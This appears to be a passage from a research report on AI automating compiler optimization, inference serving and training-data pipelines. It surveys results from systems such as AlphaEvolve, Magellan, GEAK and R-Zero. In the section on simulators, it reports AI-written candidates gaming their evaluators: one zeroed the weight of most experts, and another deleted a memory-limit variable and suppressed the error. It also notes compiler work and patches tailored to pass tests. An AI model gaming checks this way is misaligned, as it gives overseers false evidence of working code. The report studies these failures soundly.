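A less invasive method is to change the list of passes that produces the compiled code instead of editing the code itself. *AutoPass* (2026) describes agents that edit LLVM's sequence of passes for a given program, check that the new sequence is valid, and refine it using measured running times. As with AlphaEvolve's edits, the process has to be repeated for each program.

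### Better heuristics for every program

Google was replacing compiler heuristics with machine learning before language models could write useful code. Its 2021 MLGO project let LLVM use a trained neural network for inlining and, later, register allocation. The networks could beat the hand-written rules, but engineers had to build a network into the compiler and might have to repeat much of that work for a new pass, goal or chip.

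*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov et al., 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write the heuristics as ordinary C++ code instead. The language model writes a template that leaves thresholds and other numbers open. The system rebuilds the compiler with this code, compiles a large real program and measures the result. A conventional search tool then tries different numbers without rebuilding the compiler, and the best score goes back to AlphaEvolve for the next template. In the inlining experiment, leaving the numbers to the search tool cut the share of unusable candidates from over 65% to 13%.

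Magellan's first target was inlining to make programs smaller, which is useful on devices such as phones. After a day and a half of search, its heuristic made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard heuristic did. LLVM inlines less to keep programs small, while Magellan's heuristic readily inlines any function called from only one place, because the compiler can then delete the original copy. Magellan's heuristic has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, although LLVM's must also handle speed.

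The size reduction held up on later versions of the application, taken over four consecutive months. On more than ten other production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%. But the neural network Google already used achieved 8.52% on the same programs, so most of the reduction was available without a language model. Magellan mainly added a heuristic that people can read and maintain. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's ideas for compilers had cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%, probably referring to the same work.

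Making programs faster was much harder. Running times are noisy, and every trial requires compiling and running a large program. Chen and colleagues used Clang, LLVM's own C and C++ compiler, as the test program. Starting from a heuristic that never inlined anything, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck at 2.4% slower than LLVM's heuristic. Gemini 3 Pro, given the same start, couldn't beat LLVM's heuristic in about a week. It got ahead, by 0.61%, only when it started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempt. That small gain was measured on the same program that had guided the search, so it may not carry over to others.

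Results for other heuristics are similar. In register allocation, Magellan's final policy gave every value the same priority and performed 0.15% worse than the human-written rule. Ananda, Gupta and Grossman (2026) used AlphaEvolve in *AI-PROPELLER* to improve code layout, the order of a program's pieces in memory. They gained between 0.23% and 1.6% on programs that the best existing tools had already optimized, including very large data center applications.

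Nearly all of these programs are ordinary software, but Magellan's two experiments with XLA are closer to AI. In one, it chose among equivalent forms of a computation and beat manually designed policies by 7%. In the other, it divided models' computations among many chips about as well as the top entries in a 2025 contest. Both scores are based on calculated costs rather than measured speedups of running models.

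### Agents as compiler engineers

In early 2026 Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler from scratch. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents worked for two weeks without internet access and produced 100,000 lines of code, and that the project cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to GPU kernels) for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

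Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug and kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then compiled most of the files with GCC, a mature compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If Linux failed to run, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could work on a different bug. This method works only where a trusted compiler already exists.

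The result was still far from a replacement for GCC. Even with all optimizations on, the code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimizations off. It needed GCC for one stage of booting Linux on x86, and it couldn't build every project. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls it a competent textbook implementation with nothing novel in it, and thinks some design choices suited the tests more than general use. Still, the compiler was better than those earlier models produced. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

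Improving a mature compiler is a different job from writing a basic one. Xu and colleagues gave agents 19 real tasks from LLVM, each requiring a new rule like the one that produces "x = 2". They then generated 18,673 variations on LLVM's own test programs to see how the rules behaved on unfamiliar code. Each model had three attempts per task.

| Model | Tasks with an attempt that was safe on every variation | Tasks with an attempt that also matched the human patch | Tasks where any attempt produced wrong code |
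|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 37% | 0 of 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 42% | 4 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 37% | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68% | 26% | 7 of 19 |

"Safe" here means that the rule preserved the program's behavior and, by a standard tool's estimate, didn't make the program slower. Rules most often failed because they were too narrow. In the example above, one agent's patch handled only powers of two, such as 4, while the human patch also covered numbers such as 15 (1111 in binary). Newer models would probably do better, since all four models tested are now some way behind the best.

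### Why one wrong rule is so costly

A kernel bug gives wrong answers in only one operation, and engineers can check for it by comparing the kernel with a slower version. But a faulty compiler rule can affect any program that contains the pattern it matches, and the programmer has no reason to suspect the compiler. As Lattner says, "Most applications can tolerate bugs, compilers cannot." In Xu and colleagues' study, human patches sometimes made programs slower but never produced wrong code.

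Magellan largely avoids the problem because existing code checks whether inlining a function is legal before LLVM applies the heuristic. A bad heuristic can therefore make a program slow or large, but not incorrect. New optimizations written by AI have no similar safeguard.

Test suites catch many errors, but even the largest have gaps. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that Csmith, which generates random C programs and compares how different compilers handle them, found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM. A version for OpenCL, a language for GPU kernels, found more than 50, mostly in commercial compilers. More bugs remain, and *GapForge* (2026), which uses language models to generate test programs, found four cases where GCC or LLVM silently produced wrong code.

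Tests can also reject good work. On one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, agents found a better simplification than the human patch, but it failed LLVM's tests because the output didn't match the expected text. Xu and colleagues submitted a fix, which LLVM has since merged. On another task, all three of Claude Sonnet 4.6's patches passed LLVM's tests but did worse than the human patch on programs the tests didn't cover.

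Equivalence checking is a stronger safeguard. Alive2, the tool that LLVM developers use, turns the old and new versions of IR code into logical formulas. A solver then searches for any input on which the new version behaves in a way the old one doesn't allow. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the change is safe for all inputs, including untested ones. But the solver sometimes runs out of time or encounters a feature it can't handle, and Xu and colleagues had to drop tasks where this happened too often. The proof also doesn't cover the later translation from IR into chip instructions.

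A compiler can also prove that its work is correct each time it runs. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a research compiler whose code and proofs Claude Code wrote in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Every optimization comes with a certificate, a step-by-step argument that the new program behaves like the old one. A checker that Claude Code has proved correct examines the certificate. If the certificate fails, Axon discards the optimization and continues compiling, so a buggy optimization can make the compiled program slower but not incorrect.

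The proofs are only as reliable as the chip model they depend on. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), Rinard ran 8,200 random instruction sequences both on a real processor and through Axon's model of it, and 82% of them exposed a defect. For example, one part of the model ordered negative decimal numbers incorrectly. Five repairs by agents, costing about $19 in total, fixed every defect the tests had found, and the next 4,600 sequences ran without one. Serious errors had therefore remained in the unproved parts, but agents could find and fix them cheaply once they had a real chip to compare against.

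### How exposed compilers are

Compiler heuristics meet most of the five tests of exposure. A machine can measure size and speed, the legality checks rule out wrong code, and engineers can swap a short C++ file in or out like any other change. Trials are slower than for kernels. Running 100 rounds of the search for faster inlining one after another took about a week. The size score predicted real use well, but there is less evidence on speed.

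The bigger limit is that compilers for ordinary processors, after decades of tuning, seem to have only around 1% in speed left to gain. Compilers for AI chips are younger and have to keep up with new hardware, and AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention result suggests that they have much more room to improve, at least for some kernels. New optimizations are less exposed to automation than heuristics, because an agent can pass the available tests with a rule that is too narrow or, occasionally, wrong.

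### Whether hand-written kernels make compilers matter less

Hand-tuned libraries already cover most of the running time of large language models, which considerably limits how much a better compiler could speed them up. If a compiler doubled the speed of everything that Agarwal and colleagues counted as addressable, running time would fall by about 4.5% for their 70-billion-parameter model and by about 29% for their recommendation model at inference.

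Hand-written kernels still go through a compiler, as the FlashAttention kernel did, so improving the compiler could help them too. A compiler pass can also be reused across many models. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, describes PassNet, a project based on the argument that language models should write passes instead of separate kernels. PassNet focuses on the many less common combinations of operations that PyTorch's standard compiler handles poorly.

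Agents might eventually make parts of the compiler unnecessary. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, investigate whether a language model can replace the part of the Triton compiler that optimizes kernels and generates the chip's instructions. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, asks whether anyone will still need machine-learning compilers if agents can optimize models directly, and quotes an answer from the team behind TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler. They think agents will still need a small, stable compiler, because otherwise each agent would have to rebuild the same basic tools before it could start optimizing. The TVM team has an obvious interest in that answer, but the argument is reasonable, because rebuilding those tools would use tokens and time that the agent could have spent searching for optimizations.

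## Can AI make inference serving cheaper and faster?

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated trends in global inference capacity and found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Any efficiency gain in inference serving lets the same chips answer more requests, including those from AI agents doing AI research.

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. During decode it produces the answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so most of its computing power sits idle.

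Batching uses that idle computing power, because the chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each of many requests. The serving system has to choose which requests go into the batch. Older systems waited for the whole batch to finish before adding new requests. ORCA, a research system from 2022, updates the batch after every step, so a waiting request can replace a finished one.

The system also has to manage the key-value cache. This cache stores the numbers, called keys and values, that a Transformer's attention layers need for every earlier token in a conversation, so the system doesn't have to calculate them again. Each user's cache grows with every token, and all the caches share the same limited memory. When memory runs out, the system has to delete cached data or make somebody wait. Requests that begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, can save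 space by sharing that part of the cache.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers have to split them up. *Elastic Expert Parallelism in vLLM* (Alroy, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that spreading a model over more chips leaves more memory on each for the cache, which suits agents with long conversations. But the chips then have to exchange more data. The system must also route each request to a server. The server that already holds the conversation's cache can skip most of the prefill, but it may also have the longest queue.

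Most of these choices trade delay against throughput, the number of tokens a system produces per second. Suppose a decode step takes 20 milliseconds for one request and 40 for a batch of 64. A user alone on the chip gets 50 tokens a second. In the batch, each user gets only 25, but the chip produces 1,600. An operator can therefore raise throughput by making everyone wait longer, so a throughput gain means little unless we also know the delay.

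### A simulator as the evaluator

Engineers can test thousands of AI-written scheduling rules without trying them on paying customers by replaying a log of past traffic through a simulator. The log records the length and arrival time of each request, and the simulator calculates how long each request would have taken under a new rule.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) argues that this makes the performance of computer systems unusually well suited to AI. As with kernels, the score is easy to compute and each trial takes few resources. A program can usually check that a new rule still does its job, for example that a load balancer has assigned every task. The code that needs to change is also often short.

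The team at the University of California, Berkeley, tried this on 11 problems, mainly with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared three such search tools on ten problems, using newer models. Searches typically took a few hours and cost at most $30. People also spent a few hours to a few days on each problem, writing the prompts and building the evaluator.

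Four of the problems concern the running of AI models:

| Decision | Best AI result, compared with the human design |
|---|---|
| Which GPUs hold which parts of a model | Equally good placement, calculated 5 times as fast (13 times in the sequel) |
| Which models go on which GPUs | About 21% cheaper |
| How to order a table's rows and columns so that prompts share more of the cache | Similar use of the cache, with the order calculated 3 to 4 times as fast |
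| How many bits to use for each column of a model's weights | Similar size, but the model's perplexity (its error in predicting text) was 14% worse |

The last one was also the longest of the 11 original searches, at 12 hours for 200 rounds, because testing compressed weights takes a lot of GPU work.

Even if AI fully automated the design and evaluation of algorithms, people would still have much of the research to do. In a survey of 31 doctoral students, Cheng and colleagues found that designing algorithms took 21.5% of the time spent on a systems project and evaluating them took 20.1%. By Amdahl's law, doing both instantly would make a project about 1.7 times as fast, if choosing the problem, building the simulator and writing up the results took as long as before.

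### Balancing a mixture of experts

The Berkeley team's load-balancing case is the closest to everyday serving. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which means their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts run on different GPUs. If too many tokens need the same expert, its GPU takes longer and the other GPUs sit idle until it finishes.

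A load balancer reduces the waiting in three steps. It spreads groups of experts over the machines, makes extra copies of the busiest experts, and assigns those copies to GPUs. It has to repeat this as traffic changes, so the calculation itself should be quick. The evaluator therefore gave equal weight to the balancer's running time and to a balance factor:

balance factor = average tokens per GPU / tokens on the busiest GPU

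The search started from the open-source balancer of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which sorts the experts by load and gives each in turn to the GPU with the least work so far. Its slow Python loop took about 540 milliseconds and reached a balance factor of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect balance. The researchers also had access to an unpublished balancer from a leading AI company, which reached the same balance in 19.6 milliseconds.

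OpenEvolve ran for 300 rounds with two small Gemini models, taking about five hours and costing less than $10. The simulator had only 168 lines of code, and its traffic came from chatbot conversations and school mathematics problems.

The search's two main discoveries were to replace the loop with operations that handle all the experts at once, and to assign the experts to GPUs in a zigzag order. For example, if eight experts with loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are assigned to four GPUs in the same order in both rounds, the GPUs get loads of 12, 10, 8 and 6. If the second round is reversed, every GPU gets 9. The pattern fixes each expert's place in advance, so the code doesn't need a loop to find the least busy GPU.

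The zigzag didn't help at first, and sometimes made the balance worse. The search made its large gain when it applied the zigzag in several stages of the algorithm. The final version ran in 3.7 milliseconds, about a fifth of the time the company's balancer took. That balancer already used a zigzag, but its code was private, so the models probably rediscovered the idea. The search had less success with copying busy experts, and after many wasted rounds it returned to the obvious rule of copying only the overloaded ones.

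In the follow-up paper, another search tool, ShinkaEvolve, cut the time to 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times as fast as the company's balancer. That result somewhat overstates how well the method works. Cheng and colleagues ran each of six combinations of search tool and model three times, and only one combination had a higher average score on this problem than the human design.

More importantly, these speedups apply to the balancer, not the model. The balance factor stayed at 0.66, so the busiest GPU still had about 1.5 times the average load. If serving stopped once a minute for the calculation, cutting the calculation from 19.6 to 3.7 milliseconds would save less than 0.03% of the time. If it stopped once a second, the cut would save 1.6%. A faster calculation could be worth more if it let operators rebalance more often, but moving the experts between GPUs also takes time.

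*Automating Algorithm Discovery*, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, describes a plan to add the new balancer to vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system, but does not measure how much it would speed up serving. Rebalancing can also leave GPUs with uneven loads, which a faster calculation would not fix. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports this problem in SGLang, another open-source serving system, even with an expert balancer switched on. SGLang's developers have since added two methods that adjust the load when tokens are sent to the experts.

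### A scheduling rule that fits on one line

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is supported by much better evidence from real use. Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines across the company's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle, so bad assignments waste capacity Google has already paid for.

Borg first works out which machines could run a job and then ranks them. AlphaEvolve wrote a new formula for the ranking:

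score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, although Borg also takes other goals into account. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room. The sum of the last two is smallest when c and m are equal, meaning the job would use up the same share of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory.

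Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 16 cores and 32 GB free has c = m = 0.25 and scores −2.5. A machine with 8 cores and 80 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. Placing the job on the second machine would have left 72 GB of free memory with only 4 free cores to use it.

AlphaEvolve evaluated candidate rules in a simulator that used past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines. The team then tested the new rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the one already in production. After Google installed the new rule everywhere, measurements across the data centers matched the simulator's results. Google DeepMind reported that by May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing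 resources.

The rule was much easier to deploy because it was short. An engineer can read its four terms, predict how they will handle an unusual job, and find the fault if something goes wrong. The team had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network for the ranking, but chose AlphaEvolve's code because it performed better and people could understand and debug it. A bad ranking could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg had already ruled those machines out.

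However, the rule deals with processors and memory for Google's jobs in general, not just AI, so the 0.7% doesn't measure how much cheaper Gemini became to run.

### Optimizing a running server

Two projects from 2026 start from a running model and work down to whatever is slowing it. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes a system of agents for AMD's GPUs. It puts a test load on an SGLang or vLLM server, records where the time goes, and ranks the kernels by a simple form of Amdahl's law:

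priority = share of GPU time × achievable speedup

GEAK first tries changes that take little work, such as different server settings or another existing version of a kernel. Its agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, write new kernels only after that. An ordinary program controls the order of work and the budget, and a separate agent repeats every measurement in a clean copy of the code. GEAK then installs the change in the server, checks that the model's output still matches, and keeps the change only if the whole server gets faster.

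GEAK raised throughput by 25% to 108% on the five models AMD tested. AMD's fullest figures are for MiniMax M3, where output with 64 requests running at a time rose 42%, from 1,184 to 1,683 tokens a second. The median wait for the first token fell from 1.9 seconds to 0.94, and the time for each later token fell from 51 milliseconds to 36, so GEAK did not raise throughput by lengthening delays.

The gains came mostly from kernels, not from better batching or routing. On one 14-billion-parameter model, throughput rose by 96%, so the same work took 51% of the time. The matrix multiplication kernel that GEAK replaced must therefore have taken at least 49% of the original time. For a similar model with a 60% gain, GEAK moved the multiplication from Triton to CK, one of AMD's own kernel libraries. This suggests that the server's default kernels were far from the best available for AMD's chips, and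 a better-tuned server would gain less. AMD tested with fixed prompt and answer lengths and describes the results as evidence about particular workloads.

*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains over a weaker baseline, PyTorch's eager mode, which runs operations one by one without compiling them together. The system profiles a user's inference script, has agents rewrite the slowest parts, and tests each new part inside the model. Across ten models, the average speedup was 3.91 times on NVIDIA's A100 GPU and 6.98 times on the newer H100.

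The averages also depend heavily on less common architectures. One small Mamba model, which has no attention layers, became almost 33 times as fast on the H100. The four standard Transformers averaged speedups of about 2.2x on the A100 and 2.5x on the H100. Zeng and colleagues' attention code was competitive with expert kernels such as FlashAttention in some settings and slower in others. All the tests used a single GPU, without a serving system's continuous batching or mix of users.

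### From the simulator to production

Zeng and colleagues found several kernels that performed well when tested alone but poorly in a full model. One convolution kernel was much faster in its own test but made the whole model slower. The test loaded the kernel's input from slow memory each time, whereas in the model the previous layer had just left that input in the fast cache. Another kernel read past the end of its data. This was harmless in the test because the neighboring memory happened to be readable, but it could crash the full model. A third sped up attention during prefill but did not help during decode.

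The same thing can happen with a scheduling rule if its simulator leaves out part of the system. In a Berkeley problem about copying data between clouds, one search tool generated advice to reuse the same network links, which looked cheap but caused congestion and slowed the transfers. The advice lowered scores because the simulator included congestion, but one without it would have raised them.

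Traffic also changes, which can make an evolved rule less effective. The Berkeley team evolved a rule for using cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When the search was given only one pattern of availability, the resulting rule did worse on others. More detailed feedback didn't necessarily help either. Rules cut costs by 7.7% when the search was given only the total cost, 13.0% when it also got the five worst cases, and 10.2% when it got a full breakdown of every case. Cheng and colleagues attributed the last result to overfitting.

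Another weakness of a replayed log is that it fixes when each request arrives. An agent sends its next request only after receiving the last answer, so a faster server would get requests sooner than the log shows. Rare failures are even harder to test this way, because a log from a good month may contain no broken network switch or sudden rush of very long prompts. A rule can then score well without ever handling either.

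Some candidates exploit the simulator. During the load-balancing work, a model got an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight, until the researchers required at least one copy of each. A program for placing models on GPUs deleted the variable for the memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running. Cheng and colleagues found such exploits more common when the AI could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only the relevant function.

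They recommend testing candidates first with a rough cost formula, then with more detailed simulators, and finally on the real system, so that only the best candidates reach the expensive tests. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule went through a version of this process. Their approach still works best on small, separate pieces of code such as schedulers and cache managers. It does much worse when several components have to change together, as some of the harder problems in serving require.

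### How much of the growth in inference capacity is due to AI

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity (measured in 8-bit operations) grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.77 times as much agent work as a year before (4.6 / 2.6).

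The 77% estimate combines chip sales with an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), which was designed to compare hardware by its memory and the links between chips as well as its arithmetic speed. Decode depends heavily on memory, so newer chips with faster memory could produce much or all of the gap without any change in the software. The estimate is therefore not evidence of progress in serving software.

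The figures therefore don't show what share is due to AI. AlphaEvolve's 0.7% is the best-supported gain from AI in this layer, but it is tiny compared with 77% and came before the year in question. GEAK's gains and the 60% that KernelEvolve added on one of Meta's advertising models are comparable in size, but they apply to single models. Converting them into a share of world capacity would require knowing how much of the world's traffic runs on code that AI has improved.

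## How much of the data pipeline can AI run and improve?

People who work on a data pipeline keep it running, choose which data to use and make new data. How much of this work AI can take over depends mainly on how long it takes to find out whether a change worked. When a job that downloads web pages crashes, an agent can read the error message, fix the code and rerun the job within minutes. But people can judge a new mix of mathematics, news and fiction only after training a model on it. New data is quick to check only if it comes with a test, as a programming exercise does.

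Keeping a pipeline running is mostly ordinary software work, and AI already does a lot of that. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese explainer on self-improving AI, reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026. The figure covers all of the company's code, so it is only indirect evidence about data pipelines. Some faults are also hard to detect because they don't cause a crash. For example, if a filter accidentally deletes every page with a table in it, nobody may notice until a model turns out to be bad at reading tables.

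### Scoring documents and setting the mixture

Nobody can read hundreds of billions of words of web text, so small models filter it. One common method is to train a classifier to distinguish examples of good writing, such as clear answers from a question-and-answer forum, from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores every document by how much it resembles the good examples, and the pipeline keeps those with the highest scores. Another method uses a small language model to measure each document's perplexity, or prediction error. Very predictable text is often boilerplate and very unpredictable text is often garbage, so a filter may keep only the middle range.

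Setting the proportions of topics in the training data takes training runs, usually on models smaller than the final one. RegMix trains many small models on random mixtures, fits a formula that predicts a model's error from the proportions, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted error. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 128 such runs to set the proportions of 24 topics.

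On NanoChat, an open project for training small language models cheaply, people cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 27% just by switching to ClimbMix, a dataset from NVIDIA. Meng and colleagues then tested whether agents could do better by choosing the best 2.6% of ClimbMix's 553 million documents.

The agents wrote programs that selected documents by features such as length, topic, perplexity and variety of wording. The system trained four copies of a 125-million-parameter model on a sample of each selection, which took about ten minutes on four GPUs, and returned the average score. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each tried 200 programs to lower the error in predicting unseen ClimbMix text and another 200 to raise the score on CORE, a set of 22 reading, reasoning and knowledge tasks.

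The program with the lowest prediction error picks a third of its documents at random to keep the selection broad. For the rest, it draws documents at random, groups them in threes, adds random noise to their scores, and keeps the highest-scoring document in each group. Predictable text scores well only if its wording is also varied, so repetitive boilerplate doesn't score well.

Both winning programs beat the classifier, the perplexity filter and RegMix on prediction error at nearly every model size. But all three of those human-designed methods did worse than picking documents at random, probably because NVIDIA had already filtered ClimbMix heavily. The test text also came from ClimbMix, which favors a random sample. Random choice is therefore the baseline to beat:

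| Model size (parameters) | Error with random choice | Program chosen for low error | Program chosen for CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

The gains were under 0.2% and disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters. The program that did best at 897 million parameters had done worse than random choice at 125 million, the size used for the search. At the largest size, it scored 0.273 on CORE, against 0.261 for random choice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

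Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism Part II*, got a larger gain by having AI clean documents as well as filter them. They divided 672 billion tokens of academic web text into eight categories. For each category, one model looked for common defects, a second wrote cleaning instructions, a third applied them to 500 documents, and a fourth rated a sample of the results from 1 to 10. After 30 rounds, they used the highest-rated instructions to clean the whole category. The instructions were mostly to remove web clutter and repair formatting, while protecting things like equations and drug names.

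The team then trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each. The model trained on cleaned data averaged 44.13 across 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for the uncleaned data and 42.42 for DCLM, a respected open dataset that people had filtered with a classifier. But four multiple-choice tests of general and medical knowledge account for 88% of the gain over uncleaned data. The model trained on uncleaned data scored close to chance on those four, so some of the gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. On the other 14 benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.6 points, and the model trained on DCLM beat the one trained on cleaned data by an average of about 2.4 points. Mi and colleagues note that comparing academic text with a general dataset may not be entirely fair.

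Differences in data quality show up faster in post-training, the later stages that turn a basic model into an assistant or agent, so agents working on the data can get feedback sooner. *CurateEvo* (2026) describes an agent that studies a trained model's failures, rewrites the code that selected its training data, and undoes the change if the next model is no better for its cost.

### Models that write their own exercises

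Most methods for making data with AI follow the same steps. A model generates attempts, a check verifies them, and the model trains on the ones that pass. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) is an early example. As 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 explains, the model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the system kept the reasoning only if it led to the correct answer. People still supplied the questions and answers, and the check also accepted faulty reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer.

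Later systems don't need human-written questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model invents and solves coding tasks, such as predicting a program's output or writing a program that fits given examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right, so the system doesn't need a human answer key either.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do the same for mathematics without running any code. They start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is

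reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns the full reward of 1, while one on which nine agree earns only 0.2. This pushes the Challenger towards questions at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, the system keeps those where between three and seven answers agree, and the Solver trains to give the majority answer. Then the next round begins.

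Three rounds of R-Zero raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1, about the same gain as training it on a set of human-labeled problems. Using R-Zero first and then training on the labeled problems raised the score to 51.3.

The labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. When Huang and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o's answers, 79% matched in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. If the Solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the mistake becomes the label and training reinforces it. The model's score fell to 46.5 in the fourth round, and smaller models peaked earlier.

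The same decline has appeared with images. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that label accuracy in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about pictures, fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. The paper's method has a model list the objects in a picture and checks each claim in the list separately. An ordinary program then writes questions from the list and computes the answers. The arithmetic is always right, but an error in the list can still produce a wrong label.

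Repetitive questions may be another cause, besides bad labels. *R-Diverse* finds that R-Zero's questions can look varied while relying on the same few patterns, partly because it penalizes repetition only within each batch. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) addresses both problems by showing the Challenger a few human examples and mixing some human questions into the training set.

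Some loops keep improving models for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images without outside data, was still producing gains in its fifth round. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for information and matches or beats strong systems trained on human-prepared questions.

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to write better training material. In SEAL, an MIT system described by 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, a model reads a new text and writes its own study notes, and the system trains a copy of the model on them. The model is rewarded for notes that produce a better copy. After two rounds, accuracy on questions about the texts rose from 32.7% to 47.0%, and the model's notes worked better than ones GPT-4.1 had written. But the method takes a lot of compute, because testing each set of notes requires training and evaluating a model.

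### Does training on AI output ruin a model?

According to a well-known argument, any such loop must eventually fail. Suppose the word "heron" makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that "heron" never appears in the sample is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the model won't use the word, and the next model can't learn it from the first one's output. Each generation permanently loses a few more rare features of human text in this way.

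Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. They attribute it mainly to sampling, but also to errors that models make and later models inherit. They prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the one before, the curve eventually shrinks to a single point.

They also tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they first trained on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of every passage, and those continuations became the next generation's training set. When they kept none of the original text, the models became clearly worse at predicting real articles, and some began producing text that the first model would never have written. Performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text.

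Companies don't normally throw away their human data each time they train a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether keeping the old data changes the results, using small language models trained on simple children's stories. Error rose with every generation of models when new AI stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals.

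A simple mathematical model helps explain why. When each generation's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is n times as large. When the data accumulates, the new material in round i is only a fraction of the whole and adds only about 1/i² as much error. The total then never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from one round, because that is the limit of the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. If each round instead uses a larger set of purely synthetic data, the error grows slowly but without limit.

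Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, however, that keeping the old data only slowed the decline for one type of image model. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and another result in which collapse persists even when real data is mixed in. The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth round of one experiment and then leveled off, one team called it collapse and another took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions avoidable but take the loss of rare material seriously.

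Checking the AI's output before training on it also helps. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated into blurs without a check, but when a filter removed bad ones, they became about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

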